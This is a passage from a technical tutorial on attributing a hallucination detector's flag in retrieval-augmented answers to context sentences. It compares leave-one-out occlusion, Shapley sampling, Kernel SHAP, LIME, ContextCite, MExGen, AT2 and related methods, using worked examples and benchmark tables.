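| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 only | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Removing either sentence alone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.7, so each gets an effect of −0.6. Removing both also raises it to 0.7, so the two individual effects add up to −1.2, twice the effect of removing both sentences together.

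The ranking is fine here, since both sentences are essential and sentence 3 is not, but it is an error to treat the effects as shares of a total. The same error can arise with a flagged answer. If sentence 2 dated the tunnel to 1929, the two sentences would contradict 1932 together but not separately, and occlusion would give each full credit for the contradiction.

### How leave-one-out relates to Shapley values

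Both failures have the same source, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, make visible by splitting the Shapley value in two. Suppose we add the $n$ units to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the score changes when unit $i$ arrives. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average of these changes. Unit $i$ arrives last in $1/n$ of the orders, and the change is then its leave-one-out effect. Hence

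$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\,e_i + \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R:\ i \text{ not last}} \big[F(P_R \cup \{i\}) - F(P_R)\big],$$

where $P_R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in the order $R$. Occlusion looks only at the last position. A duplicated sentence contributes nothing there because its copy has already arrived, and a sentence that needs a partner contributes everything there because the partner is already in place.

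Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values for any score, except in a degenerate case where units affect the score only when added last. This conclusion is too strong, because the two values are also equal when each unit changes the score by the same amount whatever else is present. The scoring rule they construct earlier in the same paper, for tracing attention through a model's layers, has this property. The formula shows that the two values can differ only when units interact. For the two bridge sentences, the Shapley values would be 0.15 each in the first case and −0.3 each in the second.

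### Removing pairs and groups

The direct remedy is to remove units together. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) likewise recommend joint interventions when a claim has alternative sources among language-model agents that pass messages to one another. When they gave every agent an identical clone, the leave-one-out ranking had no correlation with the ranking by exact Shapley values.

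For two units, the joint effect is

$$e_{ij} = F(c) - F(c \setminus \{i,j\}),$$

and the useful comparison is with $e_i + e_j$. In the first bridge case the joint effect is 0.3 and the sum is 0, which indicates duplicated evidence. In the second the joint effect is −0.6 and the sum is −1.2, which indicates evidence that works only in combination.

Testing every pair is feasible for chunks but takes a lot of computation for sentences. Five chunks have 10 pairs, while 40 sentences have 780, and catching a fact that appears in three sentences would mean testing 9,880 triples. Grouping sentences by content before scoring usually takes less computation. A developer can use text similarity or an entailment model to find sentences that state the same fact, then delete them as one unit. In the bridge example, the group of sentences 1 and 2 gets 0.3 and sentence 3 gets 0. The developer has to delete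 the whole group together because, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, most attribution methods have no general rule for combining the scores of separate tokens when the usefulness of one may depend on another.

Scoring the empty context $\varnothing$ takes one extra pass and shows whether any of this is necessary. If units don't interact, their effects add up to the total change $F(c) - F(\varnothing)$, so a mismatch indicates interaction. In the bridge cases, the total changes are 0.3 and −0.6, but the effects sum to 0 and −1.2. For scores near 0 or 1, the comparison should use log-odds, because probabilities can create a mismatch even when units don't interact. A match is weaker evidence that units don't interact, since duplicated evidence in one place can offset joint evidence in another.

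If the sum is suspiciously small, a developer can also delete one suspect sentence permanently and rerun occlusion on the rest. Without sentence 1, sentence 2 gets an effect of 0.3. Another option is to start from an empty context and add each unit on its own. This gives each duplicated sentence 0.3 and each sentence that needs a partner 0, so it fails in the opposite way from occlusion. A unit that scores zero by removal and high by addition probably has a duplicate. Each option takes about as many passes as the first run, but the one-sentence contexts that addition creates may be unlike anything in the detector's training data.

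### Bouke's test on RAG answers

The likelihood gap that Bouke used to score sentences comes from only two passes, one with the full context and one with none. The study also ran leave-one-out over the five chunks of each context, which makes seven passes per answer, or $K+2$ for $K$ chunks. With $L(c)$ again standing for a sentence's average log-probability per token, the leave-one-out measure is the largest drop from removing a single chunk:

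$$\text{drop} = \max_k \big[L(c) - L(c \setminus s_k)\big].$$

The chunk $s_k$ whose removal causes the largest drop is the candidate supporting passage for the sentence. The drop works well when one chunk supports the sentence, and the gap also detects support spread over several chunks.

The likelihood contrast predates Bouke, which doesn't claim it as new. CoCo (2021) masked the source text relevant to a summary and measured how far the probability of the summary's tokens fell. PMI-Faith (2023) scored dialogue replies by how much information they shared with a grounding document, given the conversation. ConSens (2025) divided an answer's perplexity without the context by its perplexity with it. Perplexity is $e^{-L}$, so the logarithm of that ratio is the gap computed over a whole answer. Bouke's contribution was to measure the contrast sentence by sentence and compare it with trained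 fact-checkers on the same inputs.

The table below compares methods by sentence-level AUROC. The RAGTruth tests used a sample of 600 answers, half of them hallucinated. The first two rows used a 14-billion-parameter model as the scorer. The classifier in the second row combines six measures from the seven passes with perplexity and answer length, and Bouke refitted it on labelled data from each benchmark. AlignScore, like MiniCheck, is a trained entailment model. Where Bouke tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best.

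| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, two passes | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Classifier on all seven passes | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model, chunk by chunk | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language-model judge (14B) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

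ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) fits a linear model to the scores from many random deletions. The classifier beat it by a statistically significant margin on RAGTruth and TofuEval but, unlike ContextCite, it was trained on labelled examples. The gap, used without labels, scored slightly higher than ContextCite on RAGTruth, the same on TofuEval and lower on RAGBench. The leave-one-out drops alone scored about 0.71 on RAGTruth, a little below ContextCite. These results give no reason to prefer single removals to random ones for detection.

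The trained verifiers were generally stronger. MiniCheck and the judge clearly beat the classifier on RAGTruth, but only the judge stood out on RAGBench. The RAGBench figures are harder to interpret because Bouke's 1,800-token cap cut text from nearly a quarter of the cases. Adding the likelihood measures raised the weaker verifiers' RAGTruth AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, but did not help the judge or MiniCheck on the full context.

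For detection alone, the leave-one-out passes hardly justified their extra computation. Features from the full and empty contexts reached 0.753 on RAGTruth, and adding the leave-one-out features raised this only to 0.763. Bouke estimates that the seven-pass classifier needed about 25 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck on the full context, and MiniCheck was more accurate. The two-pass gap with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer reached 0.717 using about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation.

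The leave-one-out passes add the candidate passage, and Bouke checked its quality on RAGTruth. For 556 grounded sentences, a language-model judge rated the returned chunk as fully or partly supporting the sentence in 88.1% of cases, compared with 16.4% for a random chunk from the same context. It rated only 36.9% of the returned chunks as giving full support. Three annotators graded a separate set of 120 grounded sentences and found full support in 58% of cases and at least partial support in 82.5%. They agreed closely on whether a chunk supported the sentence at all, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.94.

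This is good evidence that leave-one-out usually finds a relevant chunk for a sentence that the context supports. But both checks covered only grounded sentences, and a correctly flagged sentence is unsupported. The method still returns a chunk for such a sentence, but that chunk can't be its support. The answering model may have misread the chunk, or the chunk may simply be on the same topic. We can't tell which from Bouke's figures, and we can't assume that the 88% success rate on grounded sentences applies to flagged ones.

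### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Running $n+1$ passes takes a lot of compute when contexts are long and models are large. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for generation attribution and applies them to explain 70-billion-parameter Llama and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models.

The first shortcut is caching. A language model that processes text from left to right computes each token's intermediate results from that token and the ones before it. If removing a sentence leaves the text before it unchanged, the program can reuse the results for that text. This saves about half of the computation on average, and it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast. The results stay the same apart from rounding. Caching also works for a left-to-right judge if the instructions and question come first. It doesn't work for an encoder such as LettuceDetect, where every token's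 results depend on the text on both sides.

The second shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, one at a time, and then run sentence-level occlusion on a shortened context containing only the few with the largest effects. If the context has 40 sentences in five paragraphs of eight, scoring the paragraphs takes six passes and scoring the sentences of the top paragraph takes nine shorter ones, for a total of 15 instead of 41. This relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

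Such a high correlation suggests that interactions within paragraphs were mostly weak in that data, which is somewhat reassuring about the bridge example. That may not hold for search results with overlapping chunks. Removing a paragraph reveals the joint effect of the two 1930 sentences only if it contains both. If they are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores zero, and the program may discard both before scoring any sentences.

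The third shortcut replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family, which re-scores the large model's answer. Sentence effects measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter version reached 0.88. The small model can also produce a shortlist of units for the large model to re-score. When Liu and colleagues kept only the small model's ten highest-ranked units, they retained 85% of those with unusually large effects on the large model. For flag attribution, a developer could use a smaller version of the detector. The experiments covered question answering, not hallucination detectors, so the developer would first have to compare the two versions on some real flags.

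Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast in some settings. At that speed, attributing an answer takes about a thirtieth as long as generating it. The faster settings are less accurate, so the developer has to choose how much error to accept.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the number of evaluations differently. They give each token a removal level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and the model's attention to the token weakens as the level rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then gives the slope of the score with respect to every level at once. The slope alone can misjudge the effect of a full removal when the score doesn't change linearly, so they estimate the curvature from random combinations of the levels. They then remove the tokens with the largest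 expected errors one at a time and measure those effects exactly.

The number of evaluations needed for a target error $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of context length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee depends on stability, which means the higher-order terms describing the curve shrink quickly enough. They found behaviour consistent with it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The method needs access to the model's internals, and each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary pass. It still estimates the leave-one-out effect, so a perfect estimate for the first bridge example would be three zeros.

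## Sampling many subsets of the context: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling and ContextCite

Occlusion gives both 1930 sentences in the bridge example a credit of zero because no run removes the two together. The usual remedy is to score many subsets of the context, chosen at random, so that some runs lack both sentences and their lower scores reveal that the pair matters. Most methods of this kind follow the same steps:

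1. Draw a random vector $v$ of zeros and ones with one entry per unit, where 1 means that the unit stays.
2. Build a context from the units that stay, in their original order, and score the same answer under it, which gives $F(v)$.
3. Repeat, usually between 30 and a few thousand times.
4. Fit a surrogate model, $\hat F(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i$, to the recorded scores and credit unit $i$ with $w_i$.

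The surrogate is an ordinary linear regression. The methods differ mainly in which subsets they draw and how they weight each subset in the fit. Shapley sampling doesn't fit a regression and instead averages changes in the score.

### Shapley values and random orders

Grouping the orders of arrival by which units come before unit $i$ turns the Shapley value from an average over orders into a sum over subsets,

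$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ units and $F(S)$ is the score when the context contains only the units in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ arrive before $i$. Every size of $S$ gets the same total weight, $1/n$.

In the bridge example, adding sentence 1 to an empty context raises the score by 0.3. Adding it to a context with only sentence 2 changes the score by 0, and adding it to a context with only sentence 3 raises the score by 0.3, for an average of 0.15. Adding it when both are present changes the score by 0. The Shapley value of sentence 1 is the mean of 0.3, 0.15 and 0, which is 0.15. Sentence 2 gets the same value by symmetry, and sentence 3 gets 0 because it never changes the score.

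These credits add up to 0.3, the difference between the score with the full context (0.9) and the score with none. The remaining 0.6 is the score with no context, so it isn't credited to any sentence.

An exact calculation requires scoring all $2^n$ subsets. Five chunks have only 32 subsets, so a developer who works with chunks can often avoid sampling. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) allows 10 runs per retrieved document, which is enough to score every subset of up to five documents. Forty sentences have more than a trillion subsets.

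Permutation sampling replaces the full set of orders with a random selection:

1. Shuffle the units.
2. Start from an empty context, add the units in the shuffled order and score after each addition. Each unit still goes into its original place in the text, so only the order of arrival is random.
3. Credit each unit with the change in score when it arrived.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the credits.

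For 40 sentences, each order takes 39 new runs, because all orders share the empty and the full context. Fifty orders take 1,952 runs. The credits add up to $F(c) - F(\varnothing)$ in every order, so their averages do too.

In the bridge example, sentence 1 gets 0.3 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest. After 50 independent orders, the standard error of its average (the typical distance from the true value) is about $0.15/\sqrt{50} = 0.02$. An easy improvement is to run each order backwards as well. If sentence 1 comes before sentence 2 in one order, it comes after sentence 2 in the reverse, so the two orders always average exactly 0.15. Reversal removes all of the error when units interact only in pairs, and some of it otherwise.

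### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that a weighted linear regression can also produce Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives a subset $v$ with $|v|$ of the $n$ units present the weight

$$\pi(v) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|v|}\,|v|\,(n-|v|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full context, so the program sets $b = F(\varnothing)$, forces the credits to add up to $F(c) - F(\varnothing)$, and fits the other subsets as closely as those two constraints allow. With three sentences, the other six subsets each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives credits of 0.15, 0.15 and 0, as before.

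With more units, the weights favour very small and very large subsets. For 40 sentences, subsets with exactly one sentence present or exactly one missing carry about 24% of the total weight (excluding the empty and full contexts), although they are a tiny share of all subsets. Programs therefore sample these sizes more often instead of sampling all subsets with equal probability.

Sampled Kernel SHAP values are approximate, and Randl and colleagues try two ways of making them more stable. The first draws subsets in complementary pairs, so a run with only chunks 1 and 3 is always paired with a run that has every chunk except those two. The second refits the regression many times on random portions of the recorded runs and averages the results, which takes no further model calls. They report that combining the two brings the estimates closer to the exact values. The combination can't add information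 about subsets that were never scored, so it can't make up for having very few runs.

### LIME's locally weighted regression

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 to explain classifiers, fits the surrogate only in the neighbourhood of the original input. It minimises

$$\sum_k \pi(v_k)\,\big(F(v_k) - b - w^\top v_k\big)^2 + \lambda R(w),$$

where $R$ is a penalty that keeps the credits small or few and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The weight $\pi(v)$ falls as more units go missing. A common choice is $\exp(-D(v)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D(v)$ measures how far the subset is from the full context and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, note that LIME draws the number of units to remove uniformly between 1 and $n$ and takes thousands of samples by default.

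The width of the neighbourhood changes the credits considerably. In the bridge example, a very narrow neighbourhood gives weight only to single removals, so LIME gives the same three zeros as occlusion. If all eight subsets count equally, sentences 1 and 2 get 0.15 each. If the empty context is left out and zero, one and two removals each get the same total weight, the best fit gives 0.10 each to sentences 1 and 2 and −0.05 to sentence 3, even though sentence 3 never affects the score. Fitting a straight line to part of a curved function can produce this kind of spurious credit.

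The right neighbourhood width depends on the developer's goal. A narrow neighbourhood is better for learning how small edits to the context would change a flag, while a wide one is better for finding all the text that affects the flag.

### ContextCite

ContextCite drops the neighbourhood and treats all subsets alike. To attribute a statement in an answer, the algorithm by Cohen-Wang and colleagues works as follows:

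1. Split the context into $d$ sentences.
2. Draw $m$ subsets uniformly, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for every sentence.
3. For each subset $v_k$, compute the probability $f(v_k)$ that the model assigns to the original statement, and convert it to log-odds, $g(v_k)$.
4. Fit a sparse linear model to the pairs $(v_k, g(v_k))$ and return its coefficients as the credits.

The sparse fit uses LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients:

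$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(g(v_k) - b - w^\top v_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always use $\lambda = 0.01$.

ContextCite's main example is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, written from a context of 98 sentences. The method uses only 32 runs. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 credits from 32 scores, because infinitely many sets of credits fit them perfectly, but LASSO can often find the right set if only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

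The number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter. The amount of computation therefore depends much more on how many sentences the answer draws on than on the length of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that $k$ is often small in summaries and in answers to questions. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it alone changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. This test misses duplicated evidence, so the true $k$ may be higher.

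For long contexts, 32 runs is far fewer than occlusion needs, since occlusion takes one run per sentence. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the datasets Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, have 166 sentences on average and up to 872. The same 32 runs can also be reused for every statement in the answer. Scoring single words instead of sentences takes more runs, probably because a statement depends on more words than sentences and the words interact more strongly. RAG prompts may also include document titles. In a dataset with such titles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a title whenever at least one sentence of its document remained.

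When subsets of a 98-sentence context are sampled uniformly, about 95% of them contain between 39 and 59 sentences, and almost none contain nearly the whole context. ContextCite's credits therefore describe how the model responds to contexts about half the original length. If the model responds differently to the full context, the credits won't reflect that difference.

### Three copies of the same evidence

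With two copies of the 1930 date, Shapley values and a linear fit to uniform subsets both give each copy 0.15. They differ when a third sentence repeats the date. For Shapley values, only the first copy added changes the score, by 0.3, and each copy is first in a third of the orders, so each has a value of $0.3/3 = 0.10$.

A linear fit to uniformly sampled subsets scores each unit by its Banzhaf value, the average change it makes to the score over all combinations of the other units. With three copies, each one changes the score only when the other two are missing, which happens in a quarter of the combinations, so it gets $0.3/4 = 0.075$. In general, each of $m$ copies gets a Shapley value of $0.3/m$ but $0.3/2^{m-1}$ from the uniform fit. With five copies, each gets 0.06 from Shapley and about 0.02 from the uniform fit.

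A ContextCite-style fit can therefore overlook a fact that the context repeats many times. Its credits also don't add up to the total change in score. For three copies, they sum to 0.225 instead of 0.3, and the intercept $b$ is 0.75, although the real score without context is 0.6. To measure how much of a flag the context explains, it is better to score the empty context directly than to rely on the intercept.

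### How far a sampled credit can be off

Two runs of the same method with different random subsets give different credits. When each unit is present in half of the runs, its credit is essentially the difference between two averages, each over half the runs, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs and $s$ is the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of the scores around the linear fit. With 200 runs and a residual spread of 0.15, this is $2 \times 0.15/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.02$. A credit of 0.15 then stands out clearly from zero, while a credit of 0.03 may be due to chance. With 32 runs the standard error would be 0.05, and halving an error always takes four times as many runs.

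Re-scoring a fixed answer is repeatable, so the residual spread comes from interactions between units that the linear fit can't represent, not from noise in the detector. If the units didn't interact, the residuals would be zero and a suitable set of $n+1$ runs would give every credit exactly.

Long contexts also raise the risk of false positives. Among 40 sentences with no effect, about two will have credits more than two standard errors from zero by chance, and a highlighting tool might display them as causes. The formula assumes many more runs than units, so it doesn't apply to ContextCite with 32 runs and 98 sentences. In that case, and whenever the result matters, it is worth repeating the attribution with new subsets and keeping only the units that rank highly each time.

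### Attributing a flag score

All four methods were designed to explain a model's own prediction, but they need only a function that returns a number for each subset. For flag attribution, that function is the detector's score for the unchanged answer. Subsets are drawn the same way, and the same ones can go to both the detector and the answering model. The two sets of credits are then directly comparable, except that their signs have different meanings.

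Each method needs some adjustment:

| Method | With the answer's probability | With a flag score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | averages changes in the answer's log-probability | averages changes in the flag's log-odds, and needs a meaningful score for the empty context |
| Kernel SHAP | credits add up to the context's total effect on the answer | credits add up to the context's total effect on the flag, which also depends on the empty context |
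| LIME | shows what supports the answer near the full context | shows what keeps the flag up near the full context |
| ContextCite | sparse because few sentences support a statement | may return only zeros for baseless information, and may need a different penalty |

The main weakness of the two Shapley methods here is that they rely on the detector's score for an empty context. Some detectors were never trained on an empty context, so that score may be arbitrary, which would distort every span's credit. A developer can use a short irrelevant passage as the baseline instead and check whether the ranking changes.

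The effect of ContextCite's penalty also depends on whether the scores are log-odds or raw probabilities. In log-odds, the two 1930 sentences together raise the flag score by 1.79, so each has a Shapley value of 0.90. Suppose a developer fits raw probabilities instead and leaves the penalty at 0.01. With plenty of runs and no rescaling of the zeros and ones, LASSO moves each coefficient towards zero by $4\lambda$, which is 0.04. Each of the three copies would fall from 0.075 to 0.035, and any unit with a credit below 0.04 would get a coefficient of zero. This shrinkage hardly matters for log-odds, where important effects are often larger than 1. A simple precaution is to use LASSO only to select units and then refit those without the penalty.

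If every credit is zero, that can be a correct result for baseless information, and the intercept then accounts for the whole flag score.

### What a linear fit misses

Shapley values alone don't show whether deleting one sentence would change the score. In the bridge example, each 1930 sentence has a Shapley value of 0.15, but deleting one leaves the score at 0.9. The values would be the same for a detector whose score rose by 0.15 for each sentence regardless of the other, but deleting one would lower that detector's score to 0.75.

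The table compares the real scores with a linear fit to all subsets, for the duplicated sentences and for the second bridge case, where the two sentences support the date only when both are present.

| Present | Duplicates: score | Duplicates: fit | Joint support: score | Joint support: fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both sentences | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| one of them | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
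| neither | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The fit for joint support is off by 0.15 in every row, which is the residual spread in the error calculation above. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information.

Adding product terms to the surrogate solves the problem for pairs:

$$\hat F(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, v_i v_j.$$

The duplicated sentences then fit exactly as $0.6 + 0.3v_1 + 0.3v_2 - 0.3v_1v_2$, and the joint support as $0.7 - 0.6v_1v_2$. A product term that offsets the single terms indicates duplication, while a product term on its own indicates evidence that works only in combination. But the 780 pairs among 40 sentences are too many to estimate reliably from 200 runs without further assumptions. A practical compromise is to add only the 45 pairs among the ten sentences with the largest credits.

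SPEX, published in 2025, searches for interactions among many more units. It writes the score as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set of units. A term's coefficient is added if an even number of the units in its set are present and subtracted if the number is odd. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the subsets in a structured pattern instead of independently, then uses techniques from error-correcting codes to identify the sets with large coefficients without testing every pair and triple.

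The assumption seems reasonable for a fact that needs two or three sentences, but less so when the context repeats the fact. The two-copy bridge example needs four Fourier terms, and each further copy doubles the number. SPEX may therefore suit RAG contexts with many overlapping chunks less well, and grouping duplicates first is still sensible.

### MExGen: from sentences to phrases

A developer who wants credits for phrases or words can't afford to sample thousands of units at once. MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, spends its runs on the parts of the context that seem to matter:

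1. Divide the context into large units, such as documents, paragraphs or sentences, and attribute the answer to them.
2. Select the units with the largest credits.
3. Split those units into phrases or words and leave all the others whole.
4. Attribute again with this mixture of units.

In their summarisation experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rescaled the sentence credits to lie between −1 and 1, then split at most three sentences whose absolute credit passed a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5. For question answering, they split only the top sentence, into words. They used a grammatical parser to keep phrases intact, with a limit of about ten words per phrase.

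Within each level, MExGen can use occlusion or either of two methods whose computation grows linearly with the number of units. One of these, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that uses ten runs per unit and usually removes at most three units in any run. It needs 400 runs for 40 sentences. If the top sentence splits into six phrases, the second round has 45 units and needs 450 runs. Sampling 1,000 single words at the same rate would take 10,000 runs.

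Removing at most three sentences keeps the altered contexts close to the original, but like occlusion, it handles duplicates poorly because both copies are rarely removed together. If the 400 runs are divided evenly between one, two and three removals, a given pair of sentences is removed together in fewer than one run on average. A uniform sampler removes both in a quarter of its runs on average, or eight out of 32.

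L-SHAP, the other method, averages a unit's contribution over subsets of its neighbours, which in these experiments are the two units on either side. It can detect a nearby duplicate but not one three sentences away. This is a serious limitation for retrieved chunks, where copies often come from different documents.

MExGen also handles answering models that return only text. The model writes a new answer from each altered context, and a "scalarizer" scores its similarity to the original answer, for example with sentence embeddings or an entailment model. The choice of scalarizer affects the credits. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared credits from one text-only scalarizer with credits from the answer's log-probability, the cosine similarity was about 0.61 in one experiment and 0.78 in another, where 1 means the same pattern. Flag attribution doesn't need a scalarizer, because the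 detector already returns a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues released the code in 2025 as part of a toolkit called ICX360.

### TokenSHAP and TokenShapley

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) removes parts of a prompt and has the model write a new response each time. It tests every subset of the prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of other subsets. It scores each new response by how similar its weighted word counts are to those of the original response. A token's credit is the average similarity over the subsets with the token minus the average over the subsets without it.

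Horovicz and Goldshmidt call this difference of averages an estimate of the Shapley value, but it doesn't compare the same subset with and without a token or weight the comparisons by subset size, as the Shapley formula does. When every subset is scored, it gives the same credits as a uniform linear fit, so each of three copies gets 0.075 instead of its Shapley value of 0.10. When only the single removals are scored, it can be badly wrong. In the joint-support case, applying it to the flag score gives −0.3 to each of the two sentences that support the date and +0.6 to the irrelevant one, before any rescaling, because the runs that contain the irrelevant sentence are exactly those that lack a supporting one.

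TokenSHAP's published pseudocode sets the number of random subsets by taking a minimum where a maximum seems intended, so a program that followed it literally would never draw any. To attribute a flag, the method would also have to score the fixed answer with the detector instead of regenerating the response. Fitting a regression to the same runs is then just as easy and more reliable.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For each context token, it stores the token and a hidden state that represents the preceding words. To attribute an answer token, it computes the hidden state for the question and the answer so far, finds the $K$ nearest stored states, and predicts the next token by a vote among their tokens, giving closer states more weight. The value of a subset of context tokens is 1 if the vote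 picks the actual answer token and 0 otherwise.

For such a vote, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values in time quadratic in the number of tokens. It can count the relevant subsets without listing them because a token outside the nearest $K$ has no effect.

The values are exact for the vote, but they only approximate attribution for generation, because the answering model doesn't use that vote to generate its answer. The method also has a problem with hallucinations, since only a context token identical to the answer token can get positive credit. In the bridge example, the context contains 1930 but never 1932, so if the tokeniser treats each year as one token, no context token can get positive credit for the wrong year. TokenShapley is better suited to text that the model copied and then misapplied, such as "20 to 32 weeks" in the ultrasound example. It also can't incorporate a detector's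 score.

### AT2: learning to predict the effect of removal

All the sampling methods repeat their whole procedure for each new answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead introduces AT2, a method that trains a predictor once for each language model. AT2 uses attention weights, which the model already computes as it generates text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much information the head takes from that token.

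Averaging the weights over all heads is an unreliable guide to influence, because heads have different functions. In one example, an answer about American football listed field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weight to those three numbers in the context, while two others attended mostly to seemingly unrelated text. AT2 therefore learns how far to rely on each head. The credit of unit $i$ is

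$$w_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the unit's tokens, averaged over the answer tokens. To find the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, the training procedure removes random subsets from many example contexts, records how the answer's probability changes, and adjusts the coefficients until the credits predict those changes. A new answer then needs no removals.

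To apply AT2 to a flag score, a developer would need a detector with accessible attention weights and would have to learn new coefficients from how that detector responds when units are removed. The effort could be worthwhile for a team that attributes thousands of flags from one detector. AT2's credits still combine linearly, so they have the same problem with interactions as ContextCite's. They are also predictions, so it would be wise to confirm the top few units by removing them.

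### MUPAX

MUPAX, by Dentamaro, Franchini and colleagues (2025), in *MUPAX*, also draws random subsets but fits no surrogate. It divides the input into blocks, sets random blocks to zero, and measures the error $\mu$ of the model's output against a target, such as the correct label. It then keeps only the masked inputs whose error is below a cutoff, set at the 20th percentile of the errors in a first round, and averages them:

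$$\chi(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\mu_c + 1}\, X^{c}(\alpha).$$

Here $X^{c}(\alpha)$ is the value at position $\alpha$ in the $c$-th accepted input, which is zero if the mask covers that position. A position scores highly if it has a large value and is left unmasked in many accepted inputs with low errors. MUPAX identifies the parts that are usually present when the model does well, whereas the other methods measure the effect of removing parts.

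Dentamaro and colleagues tested MUPAX on audio spectrograms of music in ten genres, photographs of cats and dogs, three-dimensional CT scans of lungs, and X-rays of the head on which a model had to locate anatomical landmarks. None of the tests used text. The researchers describe the method as deterministic, but the masks are random and they prove only that the averages converge as the number of accepted masks grows, so two short runs can still differ.

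Adapting MUPAX to a flag would take some work. Words have no brightness or loudness, so presence would have to count as 1 and absence as 0. The error could be the distance from the original flag score. In the bridge example, six of the eight subsets keep the score at 0.9, so MUPAX would accept all six. Sentences 1 and 2 each appear in four of them and get 0.67, but sentence 3 appears in three and gets 0.5 despite having no effect on the score. To correct this, a developer would have to subtract the share of all eight subsets that contain each sentence, which is 0.5. The results are 0.17, 0.17 and 0, which rank the sentences the same way as a linear fit to all eight subsets.

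## Measuring reliability and choosing a method

Occlusion and the sampling methods can attribute the same flag to different sentences, and there is no ground truth to show which is right. An experimenter can still test whether an attribution is faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts the detector's score when text is removed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions. The credits must predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for such altered inputs. The choice of interventions can determine whether the credits count as faithful. In the bridge example with two sentences that say 1930, occlusion's three zeros correctly predict the effect of removing any one span, but not the effect of removing both sentences.

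### Removing the top-ranked units

The most direct test removes the $k$ units with the largest credits, all at once, and records how far the score falls. If $T_k$ is this set of units, the top-$k$ drop for a flag is

$$\text{drop}_k = F(c) - F(c \setminus T_k).$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same test for generation attribution, with the answer's log-probability in place of $F$. A method scores well if it finds the few units that matter most as a group. Neither the sizes of the credits nor the order of the units below the top $k$ affects the score.

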